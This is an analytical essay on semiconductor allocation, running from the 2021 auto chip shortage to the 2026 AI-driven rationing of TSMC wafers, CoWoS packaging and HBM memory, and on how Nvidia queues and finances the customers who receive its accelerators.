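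Chipmakers could also free capacity by moving customers between production lines. TSMC shifted some customers from its older lines to newer ones, where it had more room, according to Business Recorder's *Taiwan ministry says TSMC will prioritise auto chips if possible*.

The practice that relied most on judgement was deciding which customers really needed chips. Mark Liu told TIME that he had staff compare data from different sources to work out which customers were short and which were stockpiling. TSMC then delayed orders from valued clients whose need seemed less urgent. "We are learning too, because we didn't have to do this before," he said.

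### What governments asked for and what they got

In January 2021 Peter Altmaier, Germany's economy minister, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua. He asked her to "underline the importance of additional semiconductor capacities for the German automotive industry" to TSMC, according to Assembly, a trade magazine. *Cooperation, Not Bartering* (2021), a commentary from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls this highly unusual because German ministers rarely dealt with Taiwan. The United States, the European Union and Japan also contacted Wang's ministry.

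Zhu (2021), in *One letter, two false signals*, objected that Altmaier was ignoring the rule of first come, first served. The minister wanted carmakers, which had given up their slots, served ahead of companies that had kept theirs. The objection applies to any government that tries to move a buyer up a queue, since the buyers pushed back have usually done nothing wrong.

On 27 January Wang met executives from TSMC, UMC and two smaller foundries. They agreed to ask other clients whether they would delay or reduce orders, and to try to run their plants at 102% or 103% of normal capacity, with the extra going to car chips. This was a large offer for such a small group of customers. If car chips took up 3% of a foundry's capacity, an extra 3% would double their supply. The true gain would have been smaller, because older wafers sell for less, so car chips probably took up a larger share of capacity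 than of revenue. A foundry can still help a small group without taking much from its other customers, but it could not double supply to a customer that already took a third of its output without large cuts for the rest.

In May, after the US Commerce Department had held a second round of meetings with chipmakers and buyers, TSMC said it had taken "unprecedented actions", including moving capacity away from customers in other industries (Taipei Times, 2021). It said it would make 60% more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020, or 30% more than before the pandemic. This implies that output in 2020 was about 19% below the pre-pandemic level, so nearly two-fifths of the increase was a return to normal and the rest was new supply. TSMC said its short-term capacity was fixed (Reuters, 2021), which means other customers received less than they otherwise would have.

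It is hard to know how much of this the governments caused. TSMC had called car chips its top priority on 14 January, more than a week before the German letter became public, and it wanted good relations with customers whose business it expected to grow. But Taiwan's ministry had already received requests from other countries through diplomatic channels, so the company may have known what was coming. TSMC had its own reasons to make the shift, but governments probably made it happen sooner and on a larger scale.

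The shift did not end the shortage. In August, three US senators from Michigan and Ohio, where many people work in the car industry, wrote to Taiwan's representative in Washington asking for more help, according to the Taipei Times (2021). TSMC had told investors in July that the shortage would be greatly reduced for its own customers from that quarter. But a car needs many kinds of chips and cannot leave the factory if one is missing. The extra microcontrollers that governments had persuaded one foundry to make could not replace chips delayed by pandemic lockdowns in Malaysia.

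During 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners repeatedly raised its estimate of the revenue the car industry would lose to the shortage that year, from $60.6 billion in January to $110 billion in May (International Business Times, 2021). By September it forecast $210 billion in lost revenue and 7.7 million vehicles in lost production, up from 3.9 million vehicles in May, according to AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021). The September figures work out at about $27,000 per vehicle, so they measure lost sales, not lost profit. The firm also pointed to shortages of resin, steel and labour, so chips were not responsible for every lost car. In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce gave a similar total of nearly 8 million fewer cars built in 2021 than expected.

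### The Commerce Department's survey

By the autumn of 2021 the American government had concluded that it did not know enough about the semiconductor supply chain to fix it. In September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) and asked for answers by 8 November. One stated aim of the request was to find "inconsistent demand signals", or orders that did not match real need.

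The questions suited that purpose. The bureau asked chipmakers for each product's three largest customers and their shares of sales, for current stocks, and for the main method they used to allocate supply when demand exceeded capacity. It asked buyers how long their purchase commitments lasted and whether suppliers had gone back on promised deliveries. It also asked them to estimate how much of each scarce chip they would buy over the next six months if production were unlimited, and how much they actually expected to get. Officials could in principle have measured order inflation directly by comparing buyers' estimates of unlimited purchases with the orders on suppliers' books.

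Answering was voluntary. More than 150 companies replied, including nearly all the major chipmakers, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that a few had not provided what the department needed and that officials would approach them one by one (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. It noted that a disruption abroad could shut a chip plant for two or three weeks, long enough to close an American factory with three to five days of stock. Median demand for these chips was as much as 17% above its 2019 level. The worst shortages were in older generations, from 40 nanometres upwards,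 and included microcontrollers and the analog chips that manage power.

The department reported no findings on hoarding or on how suppliers allocated chips, although it had asked about allocation. It promised only to look into claims of unusually high prices. The inventory figure cannot show whether buyers hoarded chips. According to Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, it came from 25 chip users and covered the products they had named as hardest to obtain. A company with a large stock of a chip is unlikely to have named it. The low median shows that some buyers were desperate, but others could still have held far more than they needed.

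Officials had more visible success at bringing buyers and producers together. After a meeting led by the White House, Ford and GlobalFoundries announced a partnership to develop chips and plan supply, and General Motors made similar arrangements with seven chip producers. These deals shortened the supply chain that had left carmakers with low priority for chips, and they gave foundries forecasts directly from carmakers.

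### Double orders and the glut

TSMC's public account of its order book changed within a few months. In December 2020 Mark Liu rejected the suggestion that customers had overstocked and would soon cut orders, telling reporters that larger inventories had "become a new norm for supply chains" (Taipei Times, 2020). At the end of March 2021 he said that clients worried about supply had been "double booking", or ordering the same chips twice. For example, he said, the world had more 28-nanometre capacity than the market needed, so the shortage was a problem of allocation that new plants could not solve (Taipei Times, 2021). Later that year he told TIME that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in finished products, so somebody was accumulating them.

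The Commerce Department reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. Both parties had an interest in their answer, because Mark Liu was arguing against American and European plans to build rival chip industries and the department was asking Congress for $52 billion to build one. The evidence partly supports both views. Plants were running above 90% of capacity, which is very high for the industry, but that figure doesn't distinguish orders for chips that customers would use from orders for chips they would stockpile.

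By July 2021, less than four months after saying that 28-nanometre capacity exceeded demand, TSMC was adding a line for that generation in Nanjing, China. It planned to start production in the second half of 2022 and reach 40,000 wafers a month by mid-2023. TSMC said that customers needed the chips urgently and that long-term demand would support the investment, but that it could not rule out an inventory correction, a period when customers stop ordering and use up their stocks.

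The correction began in 2022, as sales of phones and computers fell. Memory makers cut production, and worldwide chip sales dropped from $574 billion in 2022 to $527 billion in 2023, according to the American industry's trade association. Double ordering explains at most part of this decline, because real demand also fell after the pandemic boom.

The shortage eased later for car chips than for phone and computer chips. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *TSMC urges automotive companies to build ICs buffer stock* reports that a TSMC official advised carmakers to build up a reserve using the slack left by phones and computers. In February 2023 Microchip Technology (2023) was still telling customers that average waits would not fall to 26 weeks or less until the second half of the year, and asking them to keep ordering well ahead. Its sales then fell from $7.6 billion in the year to March 2024 to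 $4.4 billion the following year, as customers used up the chips they had already bought. Buyers had to pay for what they ordered because they could not cancel, but those who committed a year ahead during the shortage had still ordered too much.

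## How wafers, packaging and memory are shared out

Carmakers lost their place in the queue for chips in 2021 because they had cut their orders. Since 2023 nearly every buyer of AI chip inputs has wanted more at the same time, so suppliers have had to choose among customers who had not cut theirs. TSMC allocates wafers and much of the packaging, and the three big memory makers allocate HBM.

### How TSMC plans its wafer capacity

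The newest accelerators compete with phone and server processors for lines that run TSMC's 3-nanometre generation of production technology. TSMC (2026) told investors in January that it now starts planning with customers at least two to three years ahead. A new plant takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, therefore expected the $52 billion to $56 billion that the company planned to spend in 2026 to add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. He hoped the gap between demand and supply would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

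Until then TSMC is getting more out of its existing plants. It converts 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, moves products between generations and plans to close two old plants and reuse their space. It also now adds capacity to generations that have reached their target, which it previously did not do. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC had four extra 3-nanometre plants on the way by October, two in Taiwan and one each in Arizona and Japan, due to start production between early 2027 and 2028.

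A company that builds this far ahead has to decide how much of its customers' forecasts to believe. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He blamed the optimism of chief executives. Forecasts can also exceed real demand when nobody exaggerates. Suppose a cloud company intends to buy 100,000 accelerators, and three designers each expect to sell it 50,000. TSMC would then receive forecasts totaling 150,000.

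Wei spent three or four months before the January call talking to cloud providers. He asked for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, looked at their finances ("they are very rich") and asked whether they would have enough electricity. By July TSMC was checking data centres' buildings, locations and racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own team to the United States to look at construction and power supply.

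These checks go further than those of 2021, when TSMC's staff compared data to work out which customers were stockpiling. TSMC now looks beyond the designers who pay it to the companies that will run the chips. It wants to protect its investment, so it checks whether customers will install the chips, but not how they will use them.

After making these allowances, TSMC still concluded in October that demand exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC had good reason to sound confident, because Asian chip shares were falling that day, partly over doubts about how AI companies would pay for their data centres. It also made this assessment before rents on multi-year GPU leases dropped in late November.

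### Who gets the wafers

TSMC (2026) told investors in April, "We do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." Three months later, Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer allocation among ordinary processors, GPUs and the custom accelerators that cloud companies design. Making more of one product leaves fewer wafers for the others, so someone has to decide the right balance. TSMC may well treat similar customers alike, but it has published no rule that would let an outsider check.

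TSMC doesn't publish customers' shares either, but it does report revenue by type of product. Smartphone chips fell from 51% of its revenue at the end of 2020 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, when high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68%.

SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to figures Patel cited in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Nvidia's founder and then chief executive. Nvidia is the largest customer on those lines. The share left for non-AI customers would fall from 40% to 14%, so if total output grew by a quarter, they would get fewer than half as many 3-nanometre wafers as the year before. Some of them are moving to the newer 2-nanometre generation, which would offset part of that drop.

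TSMC still avoids raising prices enough to end the queue. Wei said in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said price rises in recent years had only just covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. An analyst on the January call estimated that the average price of a wafer had risen by about 20% in each of the past two years, although much of that rise reflects a shift to newer, more expensive generations.

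TSMC's restraint has limits. Its gross margin rose from 50% to 67.7% in the five years to the second quarter of 2026. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) relays an account from unnamed people in the supply chain that TSMC asserted its bargaining power more openly on its October call.

### Packaging

The shortage of CoWoS packaging that held back Nvidia's H100 in 2023 led TSMC to expand quickly. Huang told Patel that the industry had doubled capacity several times over two years, and that packaging was now in "fairly good shape". But TSMC called its packaging capacity very tight that same month, and in July Wei said it was limiting his customers' growth.

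Both men may have been right about their own position. Nvidia reserved packaging early and in bulk, so a designer that arrived later could be short of it when Nvidia was not. Morgan Stanley analysts forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%. Broadcom helps Google and others design their own accelerators. TSMC has not confirmed such figures.

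Wei said he hoped Intel's alternative packaging technology, EMIB-T, would succeed. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and customers can buy more wafers if they can have their chips packaged elsewhere. TSMC also sends work to outside packaging companies. Designers therefore have more ways around a packaging shortage than a wafer shortage, since TSMC's rivals are much further behind in making advanced wafers.

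### Purchase commitments

In a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for supply that does not exist yet, and the supplier reserves capacity in return. With a prepayment, the buyer also pays before delivery. The supplier can spend the money on equipment and, depending on the contract, may keep it if the buyer drops out.

Nvidia's commitments have grown much faster than its sales. They were $50.3 billion in November 2025, according to a copy of its financial commentary at Boardroom Alpha, and almost $100 billion in the filings that Patel cited in spring 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported $390 billion in commitments to suppliers that November, and $540 billion including promises to customers. If the figures count the same things, commitments grew almost eightfold in a year while quarterly revenue doubled.

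Supplying its latest quarter's sales cost Nvidia about $29 billion, based on the 74.8% gross margin in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of supply. If annual revenue reaches the roughly $700 billion implied by Nvidia's August forecast, the same sum would cover a little over two years. That is about how long it takes to build a plant, so Nvidia has claims on part of the output of plants still under construction. Higher memory prices also explain some of the increase, because they make the same number of chips more expensive to reserve.

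Huang has said that Nvidia and TSMC work together without a legal contract. He was probably describing how the two companies agree on Nvidia's capacity for later years, which depends on each trusting the other's forecasts. He can hardly have meant that Nvidia is free to abandon its orders, since it reports hundreds of billions of dollars in supply commitments. Wei names customer trust as one of the foundations of TSMC's business, along with technology and manufacturing.

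Huang told Patel about a similar arrangement, which he called an implicit commitment. He told his suppliers' chief executives how large he expected the industry to become and why, and they invested as a result. He said they did this for him and not for others because they knew he could buy their output and sell it on. A smaller designer could make the same case without getting the same investment. This kind of commitment doesn't appear in filings, so the published figures probably understate Nvidia's claim on future supply.

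### The memory shortage of 2026

Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as much wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory. If a maker using 100 wafers for ordinary memory moves 10 of them to HBM, it loses 10 units of ordinary memory and gains about 3.3 units of HBM, so its total output falls by nearly 7% even though its plants are as busy as before. AI demand therefore makes memory scarcer for everyone, including buyers who have no use for HBM.

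Customers have responded by signing long-term supply agreements. The market researcher IDC estimates that these agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

The effect on other customers is larger than you would expect from that share. Suppose memory makers can produce 100 units, customers want 130, and 50 of the 130 are under agreement. If the makers shared their output in proportion to orders, every customer would get 77% of what it wanted. With the agreements, the committed customers get their full orders and the others divide the remaining 50 units among orders for 80, so they get 62.5%.

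Nvidia still runs short of memory despite its supply agreements. It has close relationships with all three makers, but Martin reports that Colette Kress, its finance chief and since November its interim chief executive, said in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected. Nvidia's agreements evidently did not cover enough of the memory it needs, or did not fix the price of all of it. Kress also acknowledged that building AI data centres was causing much of the scarcity, so Nvidia's own growth is one reason its costs are rising.

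Memory makers have rationed by price much more than TSMC has. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. To earn that margin on its July costs, TSMC would have to charge about 2.3 times as much. Customers that get TSMC wafers therefore receive a large scarcity rent, while those buying memory at the going price get little or none. By the earlier reasoning about conditions, TSMC could ask more of its customers than a memory maker could.

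Nvidia is passing some of its costs on. Shilov reports that rising costs led it to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

### The buyers who go without

Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion revenue in the latest quarter, or 93%. Graphics cards for gamers, once Nvidia's main product, made up a small part of the rest. They use a different kind of memory from accelerators, but it comes from the same three makers.

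In *Bericht aus der Lieferkette*, Niederste-Berg relays a channel report that Nvidia would supply 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs in the fourth quarter of 2026 to its board partners, the companies that build graphics cards around its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed the report. Even if all of Nvidia's revenue outside data centres came from gaming, a 30% cut would reduce its quarterly revenue by only about $2.5 billion, or 2%. The cut would hurt the card makers much more because they have few other products to sell.

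Phones and computers are a far larger market, and higher memory prices affect the cheapest devices most. If a $150 phone contains $30 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60, a doubling of memory prices adds 20% to the price of the first and 6% to the second, assuming makers pass on only the extra cost. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an IDC forecast that fits this pattern. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, though this overstates the increase for any one model because part of the rise comes from the loss of cheap phones. It also expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027.

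Wei's remarks over the year show the same change. In January he said higher memory prices would have no impact on TSMC, whose customers mostly make expensive phones and PCs. In April he saw a slightly softer market for price-sensitive products, and in July he described that market as challenged. In October he was still planning cautiously for 2027 because of that weakness. High-end phones, the ones that need TSMC's newest wafers, kept selling in the spring, so weak phone sales have probably freed little capacity for AI.

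In Weitzman's formula, larger differences in budgets weaken the case for a market price, and the differences here are very large. A person who would have bought a $150 phone may need it more than a cloud company needs its next thousand accelerators, but the price of memory reflects only what each can pay.

### Do commitments shut out rival chip designers?

Patel challenged Huang directly, saying that another company may have a good accelerator but can't build it without memory and wafers, and that Nvidia has reserved years' worth of both. Huang did not deny the advantage. He called it "hard for someone else to do" and said that if the next several years were worth a trillion dollars, Nvidia had the supply chain for it.

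He defended the commitments by arguing that they create supply. Suppliers expand when they are confident that somebody will buy, he said, and with that confidence no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years. He gave the example of Micron, which invested heavily after he explained his forecasts to its managers. The argument that commitments create supply is also the standard one for long-term contracts in any industry with expensive plants, and TSMC's behaviour supports it. The company raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and Wei gave rising demand and pressure from customers as a main reason, along with inflation in equipment prices.

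TSMC could finance its new capacity without its customers' commitments. In the second quarter of 2026 it generated NT$783 billion in cash from its operations and spent NT$496 billion on plants and equipment. The commitments reduce the risk that the new plants will stand idle. Prepayments matter more where a supplier cannot finance its own expansion.

New plants can also make chips for any designer, so capacity that TSMC builds because of Nvidia's forecasts could later serve a rival, except for the part Nvidia has already reserved. The accusation is strongest in the two or three years before new plants open, when total supply is nearly fixed and an extra wafer for one designer has to come from another.

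Even so, Nvidia's commitments have not shut out its main competitors, which are shipping accelerators in volume. Patel noted that arguably two of the three best AI models, Claude and Gemini, were trained on Google's TPUs. Cloud companies also ask TSMC for capacity directly, so their own chip designs have wealthy backers. AMD and Broadcom have had substantial shares of packaging.

A start-up is in a weaker position because it has no purchase history, no cloud company asking on its behalf and no balance sheet to support a multi-year promise. It can buy only what larger customers have left, at whatever price memory makers charge that month. TSMC's claim not to play favourites gives it little reassurance, because a supplier that treats all credible forecasts alike still has to judge which ones are credible. Wei said that many new companies were entering the AI industry and that some of TSMC's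 customers were growing very fast, but he named none and gave no figures.

Nvidia gets its advantage by taking on risk. Its commitments of $390 billion equal about six quarters of profit at the latest quarter's record rate. If demand falls, Nvidia will have to take chips it can't sell, or pay suppliers to release it from its commitments. Small rivals would then get wafers and memory much more easily, though they would probably have fewer customers.

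## How Nvidia decides which customers get chips

Nvidia's purchase commitments give it first claim on much of the world's AI chip supply, but it has published no policy for dividing the finished accelerators among its customers. The fullest public account of how it chooses is the one Jensen Huang gave Patel in April 2026. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, so he again oversees allocation.

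### The queue

According to Huang, Nvidia first agrees a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The forecast doesn't reserve any chips, so the customer then has to place a purchase order. Without one, Huang said, "all the talking in the world won't make a difference". Nvidia then fills orders in the sequence it receives them.

His one exception was that Nvidia may serve another customer first if the first customer's data centre isn't ready, or if the first customer lacks a part it needs to set up the machines. He said this keeps Nvidia's own production moving.

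Suppose Nvidia can ship 10,000 accelerators a quarter, and customer A orders 10,000, followed by B and then C, who each order the same number. A strict queue would serve A in the first quarter, B in the second and C in the third. If A's data center won't have power until the third quarter, A's chips would sit in storage for six months. Nvidia can instead serve B, then C, then A. B and C would get their chips three months sooner, and A would get its chips when it can use them.

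The exception is much harsher on a customer that is only slightly late. If A's building is three weeks behind schedule and Nvidia gives its place to B, A waits at least three months. If Nvidia moves A to the back of the line, A waits six months. Huang did not say how far back Nvidia moves a customer that isn't ready.

Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder because that would be "a bad business practice". He said Nvidia sets a price, lets customers decide whether to buy, and honors its quotes even if demand surges. He said that others in the chip industry raise prices when demand rises, as memory makers have this year, but he would rather be dependable. This is close to Okun's argument that sellers hold their prices when the same buyers keep coming back.

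Nvidia can keep its prices steady and still charge a lot, and it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. Huang's promise covers only prices that Nvidia has already quoted, so the new pricing that Shilov reports for the next fiscal year doesn't break it as long as Nvidia honours its old quotes.

Huang had described the policy differently two years earlier. On Nvidia's February 2024 results call, he said "We allocate fairly" and that the company tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He added that cloud providers, then about 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, knew its product plans, the timing, the quantities and their allocation.

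Avoiding unnecessary allocation sounds like the rule about readiness. But a supplier that tells customers their allocation in advance has already judged what is fair, which a queue doesn't require. Both accounts could be true if forecasts determine roughly how much each large customer will get and the queue determines when. The more important decision would then be made before anyone joins the queue.

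Robison gives a commercial reason for the 2024 statement. If customers suspect Nvidia of playing favourites, they may order more than they need or look at AMD's chips instead.

In December 2026 Huang told senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was talking about national policy, not how Nvidia fills orders, but a queue can't guarantee that result. If a European cloud company orders the newest chips a month before an American one does, Nvidia can't both follow the order dates and put America first.

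### Where Nvidia still has to choose

Nvidia has to reserve wafers and memory years ahead, so it relies on customers' forecasts to decide how many chips to make. If Nvidia believed a customer's forecast, chips will probably be available when that customer orders, but a customer whose forecast it doubted may order just as promptly and find the next three quarters fully booked. Huang said Nvidia tries to forecast with as many customers as possible, though this leaves out some small ones.

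Large customers can also make their case to Huang in person. He denied that Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner, saying that they had a wonderful dinner and "just had to place an order". Even if that is true, most companies that want GPUs don't get to discuss their plans with him over dinner.

Huang did not define a ready data centre either. Presumably it has a finished building, enough electricity and cooling, and networking to connect the machines. These are easier to check than how badly a customer needs chips. Requiring them also makes it expensive to inflate orders, because a company that orders twice what it needs has to prepare twice the space. But the test favours companies that already own powered buildings, and most of those companies are rich.

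Nvidia also decides whom to brief about new generations of chips, and how early. Under Huang's rule the earliest orders should get the newest chips, but customers can order only what they know about. The Vera Rubin generation brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov, which is less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported. Huang promises a new generation every year, each cutting the cost of running AI models by about 90%. Even if the true figure is much smaller, a company that gets the new chips six months before its rivals has a large advantage.

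Nvidia also decides how to divide its supply among types of customer. In August Kress said that about half of data-centre business came from customers other than hyperscalers, according to Fortune (2026). The day before, Fortune (2026) reported that she expected AI labs to contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. Nothing public indicates that Nvidia sets quotas for these groups, and the shares could reflect who ordered.

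Kress offered the figure as evidence that Nvidia doesn't depend on a few giant buyers. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that its sales increasingly depend on a handful of customers, some of which may cut back. Both can be right, since a company such as SpaceX can buy on an enormous scale without being a hyperscaler.

Nvidia's engineers are also scarce. Huang called the number assigned to AI labs "insane" and said their work often makes a lab's model run 50% faster, and sometimes two or three times as fast. Doubling the speed of a lab's software on the same chips helps the lab as much as doubling its chip delivery. Huang mentioned no queue for this help, so Nvidia can presumably send engineers wherever it likes.

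Finally, Nvidia already runs know-your-customer checks to comply with export controls. Huang told the Senate that a global team evaluates potential sales, carries out due diligence and looks for warning signs. A buyer that fails these checks does not join the queue for chips.

### Nvidia's money as a way into the queue

A customer needs money to order chips and to have a building ready. Nvidia provides some customers with both, so it can influence who gets chips without moving anyone up the queue.

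Parekh explains that lenders usually finance most, but not all, of the cost of a neocloud's chips, and Nvidia's investment covers part of the rest. Nvidia also promises landlords that it will pay if a cloud company defaults on its lease, and promises some cloud companies that it will pay for capacity they can't rent out. Both promises make it easier for cloud companies to borrow.

Suppose a small cloud company needs a loan that costs $200 million a year to repay. Its data centre would earn $400 million a year when full, but the bank refuses the loan because it worries that half or more of the capacity will go unused. If Nvidia guarantees payment for 60% of the capacity, the bank can count on $240 million a year and makes the loan. The cloud company then uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

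The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing while customers are plentiful. If demand for compute collapses, it becomes expensive just as Nvidia's sales fall. Kress said in August that the risk was limited and that partners' demand was strong.

The table lists the main items from Patel, Parekh and Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics industry.

| Support | Reported size | What it helps the customer get | Source |
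|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in OpenAI | Up to $30 billion | Cash for compute | Patel |
| Investment in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Cash for compute | Patel |
| Investments in AI cloud companies | Over $7 billion | The part of a chip purchase that banks won't fund | Parekh |
| Revenue guarantee for CoreWeave | Up to $6.3 billion | Cheaper loans | Patel |
| Lease guarantees for AI cloud companies | Up to $3.5 billion | Land, power and a building | Jon Peddie Research |
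| Guarantees for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease | Up to $105 billion | Land, power and a building | Jon Peddie Research |

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for companies other than the tech giants. According to Parekh, the total includes as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments. The size of that figure suggests it includes the Ohio campus. If so, that OpenAI project alone makes up nearly two-thirds of it.

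Some of this support comes with conditions. The Ohio campus, which is due to have about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, will host only Nvidia equipment under 20-year leases, with limited exceptions. That largely shuts AMD and other rivals out of one of the industry's biggest sites. The guarantees take effect in stages, starting in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028.

Nvidia has offered smaller clouds guarantees in return for a share of their future revenue, according to Chen (2026), *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*. This gives Nvidia a reason to favour the clouds it backs, because it earns more when they have chips to rent out and their competitors don't. Filling orders strictly by date would prevent such favouritism, but outsiders can't check whether Nvidia does this.

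### Does Nvidia pick winners?

Huang told Patel that Nvidia deliberately avoids picking winners among AI developers. "When I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them," he said. He recalled that about 60 companies made 3D graphics chips when Nvidia started, and that Nvidia's first design was so wrong that anyone choosing likely survivors would have ranked the company last. He concluded that he can't judge which AI companies will succeed.

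In the same interview, Huang said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that Nscale and Nebius, two other neoclouds, would not be where they are today. Patel asked how both claims could be true. Huang replied that the companies must want to exist and must come to Nvidia for help with a business plan, expertise and passion. He said Nvidia then supports them until they can manage alone, doing "as much as needed, as little as possible".

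That answer describes a selection process. Someone at Nvidia has to decide whose business plan is good enough, and a company Nvidia turns down may never be able to order chips. Huang also justified the OpenAI investment by saying he deeply believes in the company, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that he can't judge.

His claim is more convincing if it means that Nvidia doesn't bet on one company at the expense of the others. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, and in several rival clouds. It does well if any of them succeeds, so it has little reason to care which one does. But its support is far from equal, and a developer that gets $10 billion from Nvidia can order many more chips than one that gets nothing.

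### Delays for customers who buy elsewhere

The most serious complaint about Nvidia's allocation is that the company punishes customers who also buy from its rivals. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned of such purchases. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told the newspaper that many of the people he met with would deny it if Nvidia heard about the meeting.

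Groq was competing for those customers, so Ross stood to gain from the claim. The complaint is also hard to prove or disprove, because when everyone waits months for chips, a customer whose order arrives late can't tell whether Nvidia punished it or the queue was long. Nvidia still sells huge numbers of chips to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all design their own accelerators. But it could not risk offending them, so it may treat a small cloud company differently.

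In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Antitrust officials were reportedly concerned that the company gave better supply and prices to customers that used only its technology or bought its complete systems. Nvidia said it had checked with the department and had not been subpoenaed. It also said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

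Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in July 2024 that there was a "huge bottleneck" in the supply of Nvidia's chips, but that her staff had only asked preliminary questions. That December the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs.

The French authority went further, raiding a graphics-card company, widely reported to be Nvidia, in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Reuters reported the next month that the authority was preparing charges against Nvidia.

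By the end of 2024, none of the three authorities had published a finding that Nvidia favoured or punished customers when it allocated chips. In a November 2026 statement, Nvidia said it would keep cooperating with "ongoing government investigations and inquiries", without naming any. It was probably referring mainly to export controls, because the sentence follows a passage about trade compliance.

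Nvidia could answer much of the complaint with little effort by telling each customer its place in the queue and letting an auditor confirm that deliveries follow the queue. Customers would then know when Nvidia had passed them over and could ask why. But this would limit Nvidia's freedom to make the adjustments Huang described, which may be why it hasn't offered to do so.

### Financing customers to absorb a surplus

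In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was worried about having too many chips. According to the *Journal*'s report, as relayed in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026), even large cloud providers found Nvidia's products unaffordable and were looking elsewhere, while an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was on its way. Huang responded by making more financing deals with small clouds and data-centre developers that could buy the chips.

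The newspaper also reported that Huang told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) relays this account, which describes the summer of 2026. In late August, however, Kress was telling investors that limited supply was holding back Nvidia's growth.

The two statements may refer to different years. Nvidia could not fill its current orders in August, but the supply it had reserved for 2027 or 2028 could exceed what customers will want by then. If so, Nvidia was rationing chips while preparing for a glut. In October Huang was still calling demand from neoclouds "off the charts" (Dina 2026, *Huang*), but some of that demand existed only because Nvidia was paying for it.

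Tangermann also repeats speculation that Nvidia created an artificial scarcity to justify its prices. The evidence for this is weak. A company creates scarcity by selling fewer units than it could, but Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter. The AI critic Ed Zitron claims that about half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. Even if he is right, the buyers would be leaving them idle, not Nvidia.

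More plausibly, Nvidia was cutting its price for some customers without lowering the list price. A 10% price cut for everyone would have cost it almost $11 billion in the latest quarter alone, more than its total investment in AI cloud companies. Financing customers costs less because Nvidia can limit it to companies that couldn't otherwise buy, while the hyperscalers keep paying full price. A queue at Nvidia's list price is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, since some of the buyers in it depend on Nvidia's money.

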